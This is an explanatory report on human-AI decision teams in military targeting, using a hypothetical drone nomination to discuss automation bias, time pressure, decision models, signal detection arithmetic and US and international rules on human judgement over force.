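# Human-AI Teams in Military and Security Operations: Workload, Bias and Human Judgement Under Time Pressure

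## AI decision support in military operations and the terms used to study it

Armed forces and security services use artificial intelligence to sort more sensor data, messages and reports than their staffs could read. The software labels objects in images, ranks possible targets, proposes plans and drafts reports, and a person decides what to do with the result. Researchers call the person and the software a human-AI team. They study how people behave when a machine gives them fast advice on a hard decision, and whether the team makes better decisions than the person or the software would alone.

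### One nomination, from sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a truck under netting beside a farm building at dusk. Image-recognition software compares the shape with its training examples and labels it "mobile rocket launcher", with a score of 0.87. A second program finds that another unit intercepted a military radio signal near the same spot an hour earlier, and links the two records. A ranking program puts the truck near the top of a list, because launchers tend to move soon after they stop, and proposes an aircraft that could reach it in time. The new entry is a *nomination*, a proposal by a system or an analyst to treat a particular object or person as a target.

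The officer who reviews it sees a still image with a box around the truck, a map symbol, the score, the words "two sources" and the proposed aircraft. Say she has four minutes before the truck may drive off. She can approve, reject, or ask for another pass by the drone, which would take three of those minutes.

Errors could have entered at nearly every stage. The truck may be a decoy, or a farmer's lorry carrying pipes. The training images may show another country's launchers in desert light. The 0.87 score can be read as an 87 per cent chance of a launcher only if somebody has checked such scores against the truth in similar conditions. The radio may have belonged to a vehicle that left half an hour ago, in which case only one of the "two sources" is evidence about this truck. A family may have moved into the farm building last week. The officer can catch some of these errors by noticing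 the pipes, asking when the radio signal stopped, or ringing an analyst who has watched the village for a month. She cannot catch others, because nothing on her screen bears on them.

The *targeting cycle* is the series of steps from finding the truck, through approval and the strike, to assessing the damage. Much of the software's appeal is that it shortens this cycle. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) relays reports that in the war with Iran, one such system, Maven, gave US commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. The reviewing officer's commanders decide whether she gets any of the saved time or the headquarters uses it for more targets.

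A *human in the loop* is an arrangement in which a system's output takes effect only after a person approves it. In her case, the strike on the truck cannot go ahead without her approval.

### What the software does, and where decision support stops

A *decision-support system*, such as the program that labelled the truck, is software that offers an identification, ranking or plan that a person may accept or reject. Kahn and colleagues write that military uses include telling friendly forces from enemy ones, routing, allocating supplies and setting priorities for medical care. They note that most such systems are still in research and development, though armed forces now field some.

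Different kinds of decision-support software present very different things to the user. Data-fusion software merges radar, video, intercepts and reports, so an officer sees one symbol instead of four records. Recognition software names what is in an image. Ranking software orders a list, and nobody may look at the items near the bottom. Planning software proposes courses of action, such as three routes for a convoy with an estimated risk for each. Language models summarise intercepts and draft intelligence reports, and their mistakes can be hard to spot because an invented detail reads as smoothly as a true one. The use of these models is set to grow. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff.

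None of these programs fires anything. For weapons that do, there is no agreed international definition of autonomy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, and they turn on who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A munition that circles over a valley and dives on any launcher it recognises would qualify.
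- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but a person can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles under a sailor's eye is the usual sort of example.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A weapon can find, identify, cue and prioritise potential targets and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as a person decides which of them to attack. The operator has to select a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and cannot simply authorise attacks on any tank of a given model.

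Apart from some defensive and non-lethal uses, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A purely semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review because an operator selects the target, even if the operator studied it for only two seconds. The directive may not apply at all to software that only makes recommendations, because the department excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

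Commentators routinely conflate these categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which favours tightening the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the more radical proposal of treating the whole "kill chain" (the sequence from detection to strike) as a weapon system. This has some merit, because if an officer approves nearly everything on a list, whatever produced the list has done most of the selecting. But it would make the boundary of a weapon system much less clear, since maps and logistics software also contribute to the chain.

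### The officer's side of the screen

The officer has to work out what is happening at the farm from partial and conflicting information, both before she can judge the nomination and while she decides. This is called *sensemaking*. The netting suggests a launcher, but the washing on the line suggests a household, and she needs an account that fits both. If sensemaking goes well, she gains *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Here, she would know that there is a truck, that it is a launcher and that it will probably fire on the airfield within a quarter of an hour.

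*Cognitive load*, or mental workload, is how much of a person's limited attention and working memory a task uses. An officer who reviews the truck while answering two radios and watching a second drone feed has a high cognitive load. Software can reduce that load by merging four records into one symbol, or increase it by adding another window for her to check.

*Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, by different people or by one person at different times. Two officers on the same shift may disagree about the truck, or one officer may approve a strike at ten in the morning that they would have refused at four. Noise differs from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. Even if an officer is unbiased on average, the danger to the people in the farmhouse can depend on when that officer makes the decision.

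### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Advice can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow it or reject it.

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right: the truck is a launcher | The strike destroys a launcher | The launcher drives off and may fire |
| The advice is wrong: the truck is a farm lorry | The strike kills a farmer | She has caught the error |

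As a check on the software, the reviewer is useful only when she rejects wrong advice, because the best she can do with correct advice is accept it.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The officer commits the first kind if she approves the strike on the lorry although the pipes are visible in the picture. She commits the second if a real launcher stands under trees at the edge of the frame, the software draws no box around it, and she misses it because she has got used to looking at boxes. She would have spotted it on a plain video feed. The table has no row for errors of omission, since there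 was no nomination to accept or reject. They are also harder to count, because a launcher that no one saw does not leave investigators a file to review, as a bad strike does.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite failing, is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement or than the human advice one would accept. An officer shows it if she rejects the software's correct label but accepts the same label from a sergeant whose record is worse than the software's. *Calibrated reliance* is following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. If tests have found the recognition software good on tanks in open desert and poor on trucks in villages, a calibrated officer trusts its labels for tanks in the desert and doubts its labels for trucks in villages.

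It takes many cases to tell biased errors from unbiased ones. If a system is right nineteen times in twenty, an officer who follows it when it is wrong, with no sign that it is wrong, has made an error but not necessarily a biased one.

General scepticism is not much use either, because review lowers the share of errors among approved strikes only if the reviewer rejects wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice. Suppose the software sends 100 nominations and 10 of them are wrong. If the officer rejects 20 without regard to merit, she approves 80, of which on average 8 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. If she instead rejects 5 of the wrong nominations and 9 of the right ones, she approves 86, of which 5 are wrong. The error rate falls to just under 6 per cent, but she has also rejected nine real targets.

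*Complementarity* is an even tougher standard, which a team meets only if the person and machine together outperform the better of the two alone. If software alone identifies 90 per cent of vehicles correctly and an officer alone identifies 80 per cent, a team that identifies 87 per cent does better than the officer but does not meet the standard, because the software alone is more accurate.

### Why these decisions are hard

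Some of the difficulty arises even without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. This is one man's memory seventeen years later, but it illustrates why more sources do not always make a decision safer. Sources can agree because they are right, or because everyone has heard the same radio traffic and expects to see an enemy.

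Ramos had little time and incomplete information, which is normal. Adversaries also try to deceive whoever is looking for them, a problem radiologists do not face when looking for tumours. A launcher crew will hang netting, park beside a barn and build plywood copies. The Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming and spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) among the causes of weapon failure, along with human error and faulty human-machine interaction. It also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt.

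When targets are rare, most of the flags from a system that is 99 per cent accurate can be false. Suppose that one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, and that software catches 99 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles, it will flag about 10 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so about ten in eleven flags will be false.

An officer could learn to allow for this if she found out how her decisions had gone, as a weather forecaster learns by comparing yesterday's forecast with the weather each morning. Often she does not find out, and she cannot take back a strike. From high altitude, a burnt-out truck looks much the same whether it carried rockets or pipes. She may learn which it was weeks later or never, and if she rejected the nomination, there may be nothing to inspect.

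### The official answer: a person's judgement

Governments have mostly responded to these difficulties by requiring human involvement. Directive 3000.09 obliges designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and its use. The Department of Defense also requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators and to give them transparent feedback on the system's status. The department's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reprints, call for appropriate judgement and care in the use of AI capabilities generally, so they plausibly cover the headquarters software that the weapons rules leave out.

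The directive's wording may change. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a revision, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

Bloomberg News reviewed an unpublished April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, the drafters foresee a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine also cautions against depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg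 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Two international texts explicitly mention the psychological hazard of automation bias. In the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states undertake to train the personnel who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, calls for measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". ThePrint reported that by March 2026 the draft also proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control".

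These remain drafts and pledges. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to move from the report's "elements for an instrument" to treaty negotiations. But *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the November conference ended without agreement on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

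All of this assumes that a person's judgement is a safeguard, a view shared by many people outside government. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions. Ramos, whose own judgement failed, still wants a human to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, though he says software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

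Others doubt that approval alone protects anyone. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not be enough to secure control. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, and that insisting on manual control sometimes makes accidents more likely. As an example, she cites the US Navy's instruction that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they do.

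But a catapult launch is a narrow task that the Navy has repeated many thousands of times, and its result is clear within seconds. The decision about the farm at dusk has none of these features, so the example doesn't show whether the officer should defer to the software there. Her approval can protect people only if she rejects wrong nominations more often than right ones, and she has only four minutes and a still image to judge by.

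## Theories of human judgement under time pressure

If the officer's commander gave her two minutes to review the truck instead of four, she would have to decide on less evidence. Psychologists can roughly estimate how much accuracy she would lose. They have argued for much longer about how experienced people use the evidence they have, and whether to trust their judgements.

### What haste costs

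The *drift-diffusion model* treats a choice between two answers as a running tally of evidence. As the officer looks at the picture, the tally moves towards "launcher" or towards "lorry". On average it moves towards the right answer at a rate v, but random jolts of size s also knock it back and forth, because the image is grainy and her attention wanders. She decides when the tally reaches one of two boundaries, which lie a distance a apart. If she starts midway between them, her chance of a correct choice is

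1 / (1 + exp(−va/s²))

and her mean decision time is (a/2v) × tanh(va/2s²), not counting the moments she needs to take in the picture and press a key.

If va/s² is 2 and she takes a minute on average, she will be right 88 per cent of the time. Halving the distance between the boundaries cuts her average time to about 18 seconds, but she will be right only 73 per cent of the time. Doubling the original distance raises her accuracy to 98 per cent, but she will need two and a half minutes. Waiting helps because the random jolts have time to cancel out, but the last few points of accuracy take the most extra time.

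A poor picture also reduces accuracy, but it makes decisions slower. If v halves and the boundaries stay the same, she is again right 73 per cent of the time, but she now takes 73 seconds. Researchers who record both errors and times can therefore tell an officer who stops looking too soon from one who cannot see well. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) review experiments in which telling people to hurry changed how much evidence they required, while making the task harder changed the quality of the evidence.

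*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) explains that when evidence is of steady quality, no rule is faster at the same accuracy than deciding once the accumulated evidence reaches a boundary. Statisticians worked out an early version of this rule during the Second World War. The model does not specify where the boundaries should be, since that depends on how bad each mistake would be. An officer who thinks killing a farmer is worse than letting a launcher escape should demand more evidence to judge a vehicle a launcher than to judge it a lorry.

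*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes bias in the diffusion model as a starting point closer to one boundary, and the effect of advice can be modelled the same way. If the software's label moves the officer's starting point halfway from the middle to the launcher boundary, she answers correctly 97 per cent of the time when the label is right, instead of 88. When the label is wrong, she is correct only 64 per cent of the time, so her error rate triples. If the software is right nine times in ten, and she sees the truck just as well when it is wrong, her overall accuracy still rises to almost 94 per cent. Relying on the software is therefore sensible, but it makes her much worse at catching the software's errors.

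Now suppose she is in a hurry and halves the distance between the boundaries but keeps the same head start. Her starting point is then on the launcher boundary, so she approves the nomination before she has looked at anything.

This is a calculation, and real advice may work differently, for instance by changing how quickly people gather evidence. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* fits a related model to people who agreed or disagreed with clinical advice. In both of its experiments, evidence built up at the same rate whether the advice came from a human or an AI. If people treat the two advisers differently, they probably want more evidence before agreeing with one than with the other.

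The model also differs greatly from the officer's situation at the farm. According to *Accumulation of continuously time-varying sensory evidence constrains neural and behavioral responses*, most such work has used abstract laboratory stimuli that change little while people watch them. The officer's evidence arrives in bursts, and she can ask for another pass by the drone. Most importantly, the model assumes that a person already knows the answer is either "launcher" or "lorry", but in practice someone must first work out that these are the possibilities.

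### Recognising a situation and fitting it to a story

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders usually thought of only one option, though he had expected them to save time by comparing just two. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how they made these choices, a process Klein called the *recognition-primed decision*. The commander recognises the fire as a kind he has met before and thinks of a plausible action. He imagines carrying it out, and gives the order if it would work. If it would nearly work, he modifies it, and if he can't easily fix it, he tries the next most plausible action. Researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and control.

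A commander who works this way is fast because he never compares options side by side, but he needs a good first option, which he draws from patterns learned over a decade or more. When software nominates a target, it supplies that first option and takes over the step in which the officer's experience would have counted most. The officer received the word "launcher" and a proposed aircraft rather than recognising a launcher at the farm herself, so all that remains for her is to imagine how the strike would go.

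Klein and several colleagues later proposed the *data-frame theory* to explain how people form an account of a situation. A frame is a story, map or script that connects observations. A few observations suggest a frame, and the frame guides what the person looks for and counts as data. An officer who sees netting and thinks of a launcher will look for tyre tracks and a command vehicle, and may not notice washing on a line. If she does notice it, she can question the frame, switch to another, or keep it and explain the washing away as camouflage hung by the crew. The crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, are the standard military example of people fitting data to a story.

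The organisational theorist Karl Weick had earlier made a similar argument, that people who have to act need a plausible story more than an accurate one, and often work it out only after they have started to act. His best-known case is the Mann Gulch fire of 1949 in Montana, which killed thirteen firefighters. The crew expected to have the fire under control by ten the next morning, and kept treating it as that kind of fire despite mounting signs that it was not. When their foreman lit a second fire and told them to shelter in the burnt patch, they could not make sense of the order and kept running. However, Weick relied on another writer's book about the fire, and nobody could ask the men who died what they had been thinking.

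### The case against intuition

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Figures from the training school indicated that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He named this the *illusion of validity*. He and Amos Tversky later founded the *heuristics-and-biases* approach, in which researchers look for the mental shortcuts behind predictable errors.

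One such error is *anchoring*, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number she has just seen. Researchers can ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, ask another the same question about $30,000, and then ask both groups to estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein write that the two groups' estimates can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. The higher figure makes people think of Mercedes, and the lower one makes them think of Volkswagens. People who have just been influenced by an anchor confidently deny it. The officer's anchor is the 0.87 beside the box, which she reads before she has formed a view of the truck.

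*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek out and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Agreement between sources strengthens it. Kahneman and Klein warn that people are too confident in their judgements when their evidence is "both redundant and flimsy", because their confidence depends too much on how well the pieces fit together and too little on how good they are. The words "two sources" on the officer's screen could make the officer overconfident in this way.

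Explaining away the washing might look like skill to Klein and confirmation bias to Kahneman. Probability gives a way to tell the two apart. If the officer is 90 per cent sure she is looking at a launcher, and then sees washing that is three times as likely beside a farm lorry as beside a launcher, her confidence should fall to 75 per cent. She can reasonably go on thinking it is a launcher, as long as she becomes less sure. A second, independent clue of the same strength should bring her down to 50 per cent. But if she explains away each clue as it comes, she never considers their combined weight, and she goes on believing it is a launcher when a lorry is just as likely.

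### Where Kahneman and Klein agreed

The two men spent several years looking for where they disagreed and found little. They concluded that intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse in a neonatal unit meets both conditions and can spot an infection before a blood test shows it. Stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters work in environments that lack reliable cues, so even many years of experience do not make their intuition trustworthy. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

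Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker, as an activity full of uncertainty in which good moves still reliably improve the odds. That seems too generous for warfare as a whole. They themselves stress that a professional may be expert at one part of a job and poor at another, and they cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among photo interpreters and poor performance among intelligence analysts, who may well work down the corridor from each other. It makes more sense to apply the two conditions task by task:

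| Task | Reliable cues? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a vehicle in a clear image | Yes, until the enemy builds decoys | Yes in training, with labelled pictures |
| Judging whether a missile will hit the ship | Yes, the physics is fixed | Mostly in simulators, as real attacks are rare |
| Reading a street for an ambush | Some, but they change with the opponent | Yes after an ambush; a quiet street proves little |
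| Judging who is inside a building from the air | Weak | Late or never |
| Forecasting an enemy government's choices | Very weak | Late and open to argument |

Assessing the truck at the farm involves both the first task and the fourth. An officer may be excellent at recognising vehicles but have no skill at judging whether a family has moved in, and she won't be able to tell from her own feelings where her skill stops.

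Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. Similarly, if a headquarters counted every man killed in a strike as a fighter, its officers would believe they had identified those men correctly even when some were civilians.

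Even short delays in feedback make it harder to learn from decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 video-game players in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each game lasted up to seven minutes, with a decision every minute. After a bad result, players often failed to work out which decisions had caused it, and tended to blame one of the advisers. The players were not soldiers, and the badly trained advisers appeared only in the easy games, which must have made good advice harder to recognise. Still, if people can lose track of cause and effect within seven minutes, an officer who hears about a strike three weeks later is unlikely to learn much from it.

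### Bias, noise and the consistent machine

Whether the officer should defer to software depends on what kind of errors each of them makes. For repeated judgements of one quantity,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose there are eight people in the farmhouse. Four officers watch the same footage and estimate 2, 6, 10 and 14. Their average is correct, so their bias is zero, and their mean squared error of 20 is all noise. The software returns 5 every time. It has no noise and a bias of −3, so its mean squared error is 9. By this measure the software is more than twice as good as the officers, although it is never right.

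There is evidence that consistency matters a great deal in judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from personality tests and fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although they contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked and only applied it the same way each time. A review of 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules, mostly from psychology and medicine, found that the rules were more accurate in 63, the experts were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65.

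The farmhouse example also shows that the formula doesn't account for how an error affects the decision to strike. Suppose the rules forbid a strike if more than three people are inside. The software's estimate of 5 would correctly rule out the strike, while the officer who estimated 2 would approve it. If the limit were five, three of the four officers would correctly refuse the strike, but the software would clear it. Across 200 farmhouses like this one, officers with the same spread of estimates would wrongly clear about 50 strikes, and the software would wrongly clear all 200. Squared error also treats an overcount and an undercount of the same size as equally bad, although only an undercount can lead to a strike that the rules forbid.

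Bias and noise need different remedies. A commander can reduce noise by averaging the estimates of several independent officers, and four of them would on average be more accurate than this software, with a mean squared error of 5 against 9. Asking the software four times would not reduce its error. Once someone discovers that the software counts three too few, an engineer can add three to its count and send the correction to every headquarters overnight. Until then, every headquarters using the software makes the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers it first can exploit it at all of them.

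No one can find the bias unless someone knows the true count. Kahneman and Klein write that a good algorithm needs, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. For the tasks in the last two rows of the table, where officers could use the most help, the lack of feedback that stops them from learning also stops engineers from testing their software.

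### Bainbridge's irony

An officer who supervises good software has to catch its occasional mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, argued that people are poorly suited to this kind of job. She pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks.

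The operator of an automated plant has to monitor it and take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Taking over is also difficult, because skills fade without use and an operator who has only been watching has no detailed picture of the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up such a picture. Someone who must step in at once has to act without it, probably when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

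Her sharpest argument is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" if managers install a computer because it makes better decisions than people, using more factors and at greater speed. No person can verify those decisions as the computer makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and the computer was installed on the assumption that his judgement is worse.

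The vigilance studies used almost empty displays, so they may not apply to the officer, who receives nominations every few minutes. The problem of the missing picture does apply to her. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, an opinion essay published by the US National Defense University, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose moving the human from inside the decision cycle to a supervisory position above it. Machines would observe and interpret at their own speed, and a person would return at the point of decision as a guardrail. Bainbridge argues that a person who has not followed the earlier steps is poorly placed to fill that role.

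The officer's task is not as impossible as it sounds, because she can ask the village analyst for information that the software lacks. Her check is useful to the extent that she has such information and the time to use it. Bainbridge did not oppose automation, and she cited a cockpit simulation in which an autopilot improved performance when the work was complex. Her paper is a short argument with few measurements, so estimates of the size of these effects have to come from other sources.

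The usual answer is more training, and Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most investment in it, because their operators get the least practice. She also described how a solution can make its problem worse, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies this idea to training, procedures and design themselves.

### Predictions to test

If these theories are right about military decisions, then experiments, exercises and records from real operations should show the following:

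- Under shorter deadlines, people agree with the software more often, and this includes the cases where it is wrong.
- People who commit to their own judgement before they see the software's catch more of its mistakes than people who see its answer first.
- Experience helps people to reject wrong advice in tasks with reliable cues and prompt feedback. In other tasks it makes them more confident and no more accurate.
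- Officers who share the same software disagree with each other less, even on cases that it gets wrong. Closer agreement would then be no evidence of better decisions.
- The longer the software has gone without a mistake, the more likely people are to miss the next one.

Theories conflict on how workload affects people's reliance on automated advice. If advice gives people a head start towards a decision, busy people who decide on less evidence should rely on it more and overrule it less. Yet Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign tasks when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If officers behave the same way, they will overrule the software most when they are busiest, though perhaps no more wisely.

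## When a person and a machine decide better together than apart

Testing whether an officer and her software decide better together than apart requires recorded cases where the correct answer is now known, such as drone footage of vehicles that ground troops later inspected. The software labels the vehicles by itself, one group of officers labels them without it, and another group labels them with it. The team achieves complementarity if the officers with the software are more accurate than both the software alone and the officers without it.

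### What makes the comparison fair

The person, the machine and the team must be tested on the same cases. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of complementarity, which compares the errors of all three on one task and one set of data. If engineers test the software on clear desert images and the army tests the team on villages at dusk, the difference in scores shows little about teamwork. The cases should include vehicles that the software did not flag, because a test limited to flagged vehicles cannot reveal the launchers the software missed.

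A fair comparison also gives officers the same amount of time with and without the software. If they get five minutes per vehicle without it and twenty seconds with it, a fall in accuracy could come from the software or from the time pressure.

Many studies of human-AI teams don't test the machine alone. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some with decision support and some without, and performed better relative to their workload when they had it. This kind of comparison can show that a tool helps its users, but not whether the team outperforms the tool alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term "human augmentation" for a team that outperforms the human alone, and accept that this can be the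 right thing to measure where law or ethics rules out full automation. Even then, testing the software alone on recordings puts nobody at risk and shows a commander whether the officer's review removes more errors than it adds.

### A thousand nominations

Suppose the software sends 1,000 nominations and 900 of them are right. Two reviewers each reject 5 per cent of the right ones, but the sharper reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and the weaker reviewer rejects only a fifth. These figures are illustrative.

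| | Software alone | With the sharper reviewer | With the weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right nominations approved | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Right nominations rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong share of all approvals | 10% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Correct decisions in 1,000 | 900 | 905 | 875 |

Each reviewer makes an approved strike less likely to be a mistake. But the weaker reviewer rejects strikes on 45 launchers while preventing strikes on 20 farm lorries, so she makes fewer correct decisions than the software alone. The sharper reviewer makes only five more correct decisions per thousand than the software.

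Counting decisions this way treats killing a farmer and letting a launcher escape as equally bad. If approving a wrong nomination is more than two and a quarter times as bad as rejecting a right one, even the weaker reviewer improves on the software alone. Most commanders would presumably put the ratio much higher. Testers should set the ratio before they see any results, because otherwise they could choose one that favors either the software alone or the software with a reviewer.

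*Signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1940s, separates how well a person tells two things apart from how ready she is to say yes. It needs two proportions. *Hits* are the share of right nominations that she approves, and *false alarms* are the share of wrong ones that she approves. The function z turns each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and her criterion, c, are then

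d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A reviewer with a d′ of zero approves wrong nominations as often as right ones. A negative c means that she leans towards approving, and a positive c towards rejecting. The sharper reviewer has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent, so her d′ is 1.64 and her c is −0.82. The weaker reviewer has the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 80 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −1.24. The weaker reviewer is therefore worse at telling launchers from lorries and more inclined to approve.

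If the sharper reviewer merely approved more readily, until she too caught only a fifth of the wrong nominations, she would reject about 6 right ones instead of 45. If she became strict enough to catch 80 of the 100 wrong ones, she would reject about 190 right ones. A commander can reduce wrong strikes immediately by ordering his reviewers to be stricter, but they will also reject more real launchers. To avoid that loss, he has to raise d′ through better pictures, more time or better-trained people.

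### What advice does to sensitivity and criterion

Advice should change a person's threshold, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how far the threshold should move when a device gives only a yes or a no. After an alert, the person should accept weaker evidence than usual, and when the device is silent, they should require stronger evidence. The right gap between these two thresholds depends only on how good the device is, not on how skilled the person is or how serious the mistakes are.

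Even perfect use of the advice brings only modest gains. If a person with a d′ of 1 works with a device whose d′ is also 1, their best possible joint d′ is about 1.3. On a test with equal numbers of launchers and lorries and no bias towards either answer, that would raise the person's score from 69 to 74 per cent correct. If the device has a d′ of 2, the best joint figure is about 2.06, and the person adds less than one percentage point to the device's own score. Meyer and Kuchar found that working together helps most when the person and the device have similar skill. If one is much better than the other, the pair gains little, and can easily do worse than the better one alone if the person trusts the device slightly too much or too little.

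People usually shift their criterion less than they should. This finding is so common that psychologists have a name for it, "sluggish beta" (beta is another measure of the criterion). It has been found in military target detection and in reading dental X-rays.

Advice can also change sensitivity. In an early experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, people listened for a faint sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. When the cue was highly reliable, they seemed to listen less carefully, although the sound was still a better guide than the cue. Data from another experiment suggested that people may instead look harder when an alert is on. To tell these effects apart, a tester needs to record officers' hits and false alarms with and without the advice, not only how often they agree with the software.

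### Mistakes that both make

Meyer and Kuchar's calculation assumes that the person and the device have independent information. The officer and her software look at the same picture.

Suppose that each of them is wrong about 10 per cent of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 1 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of r, the figure comes from a formula that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use in their analysis, where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates:

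P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

With r at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. The officer is as accurate as before, but she now catches only 45 of every 100 software errors, while an independent officer would catch 90.

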